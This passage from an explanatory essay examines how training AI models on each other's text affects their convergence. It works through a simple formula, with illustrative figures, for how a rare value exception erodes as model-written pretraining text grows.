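| School mathematics | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Book text | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

On the two specialist subjects, the models became more alike only when they trained on each other's text. With half the data model-written, this exchange lowered the science model's error on mathematics from 2.0 to 1.4, whereas the error rose to 2.5 without it. A lineage could therefore regain something it has lost from another lineage, provided the other shows it in text that gets passed on. The assistant's private conversations about children at risk would rarely be passed on. Vu and colleagues measured topics and error, but didn't test values.

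Liu and Han tested what happens when one model writes most of the shared text by varying the share written by Phi-2, a Microsoft model, from an equal 12.5% up to 90%. They restarted all eight models from their base weights in every generation. Raising Phi-2's share never brought the other models closer to its writing than equal shares did. A 90% share mostly slowed the group down, leaving it about two and a half generations behind.

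The models still changed in similar ways because of how they all generated text. Liu and Han's settings penalized repeated words, which caused the loss of common words described earlier. When they dropped the penalties, the use of common words rose in each later generation instead of falling. Models from companies with similar sampling settings and filters could therefore lose similar behaviors without the companies copying one another.

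Liu and Han measured the spread among the models over five generations. It fell from 101 to 21 on their scale when they used software designed to compare meaning, but stayed about the same with the software they mainly relied on. They suggest that models converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence can build up, as it could when Vu and colleagues continued training each model from its previous weights.

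### When the base model changes too

The reply that appeals to the prior assumes that every generation starts from a base model with the same leanings. If developers pretrain new base models mostly on text written by earlier assistants, the prior depends on what those assistants wrote.

A simple extension of the example shows what would follow. Consider many lineages that share the same web. Let $x$ be the share of current assistants that have the exception, $h$ the prior a base model would get from human writing alone, and $s$ the model-written share of pretraining text. Let $c$ be how often model-written text conveys the exception, relative to how many assistants have it. If $c$ is 0.8, a fifth of the signal is lost in writing, perhaps because of low-temperature sampling. The next base model's prior, and the share of assistants that have the exception in the long run, are then

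$$\pi = (1-s)\,h + s\,c\,x, \qquad\qquad x_{\text{long run}} = \frac{(1-s)\,h}{1-s\,c}$$

If $c$ is exactly 1, the long-run share is still $h$ for any $s$ below 1, because even a little human text keeps pulling in the same direction. It just pulls slowly. With 50 examples per generation, as before, an ecosystem with no model-written pretraining text closes half the gap to $h$ in about 1.5 generations. With 90% model-written text it takes about 19. When $c$ is below 1, the endpoint moves as well:

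| Model-written share of pretraining text | Long-run share with the exception, $c$ = 0.95 | $c$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% | 86% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 32% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. A moderate share of synthetic text does little harm, and most of the damage occurs when almost no human text is left. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contain model-written or model-edited text, which would put today's web near the second row if the share of words were the same as the share of pages. Developers could also push $c$ above 1 by choosing text that conveys the exception more often than assistants practice it.

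The argument that pruning exceptions leads to simple values is strongest when the influence of human writing fades, because human writing supplies most of the exceptions in a model's prior. There is then less to counter the network's own tendency toward regular patterns, and each base model passes the result to the next. The argument would still be missing a step, because more regular rules would not amount to a goal that a model pursues without limit.

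Nobody appears to have followed a series of base models in this way while tracking their values. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained a new network in every round, but they measured average error on children's stories. Microsoft's Phi family offers a hint from real model development, since its early versions were trained partly on synthetic textbooks. Liu and Han chose Phi-2 as their dominant writer because its text, before any retraining, differed most from that of the other seven models. That fits the idea that synthetic pretraining changes a model's starting habits, although Phi-2 differs from the others in many other ways.
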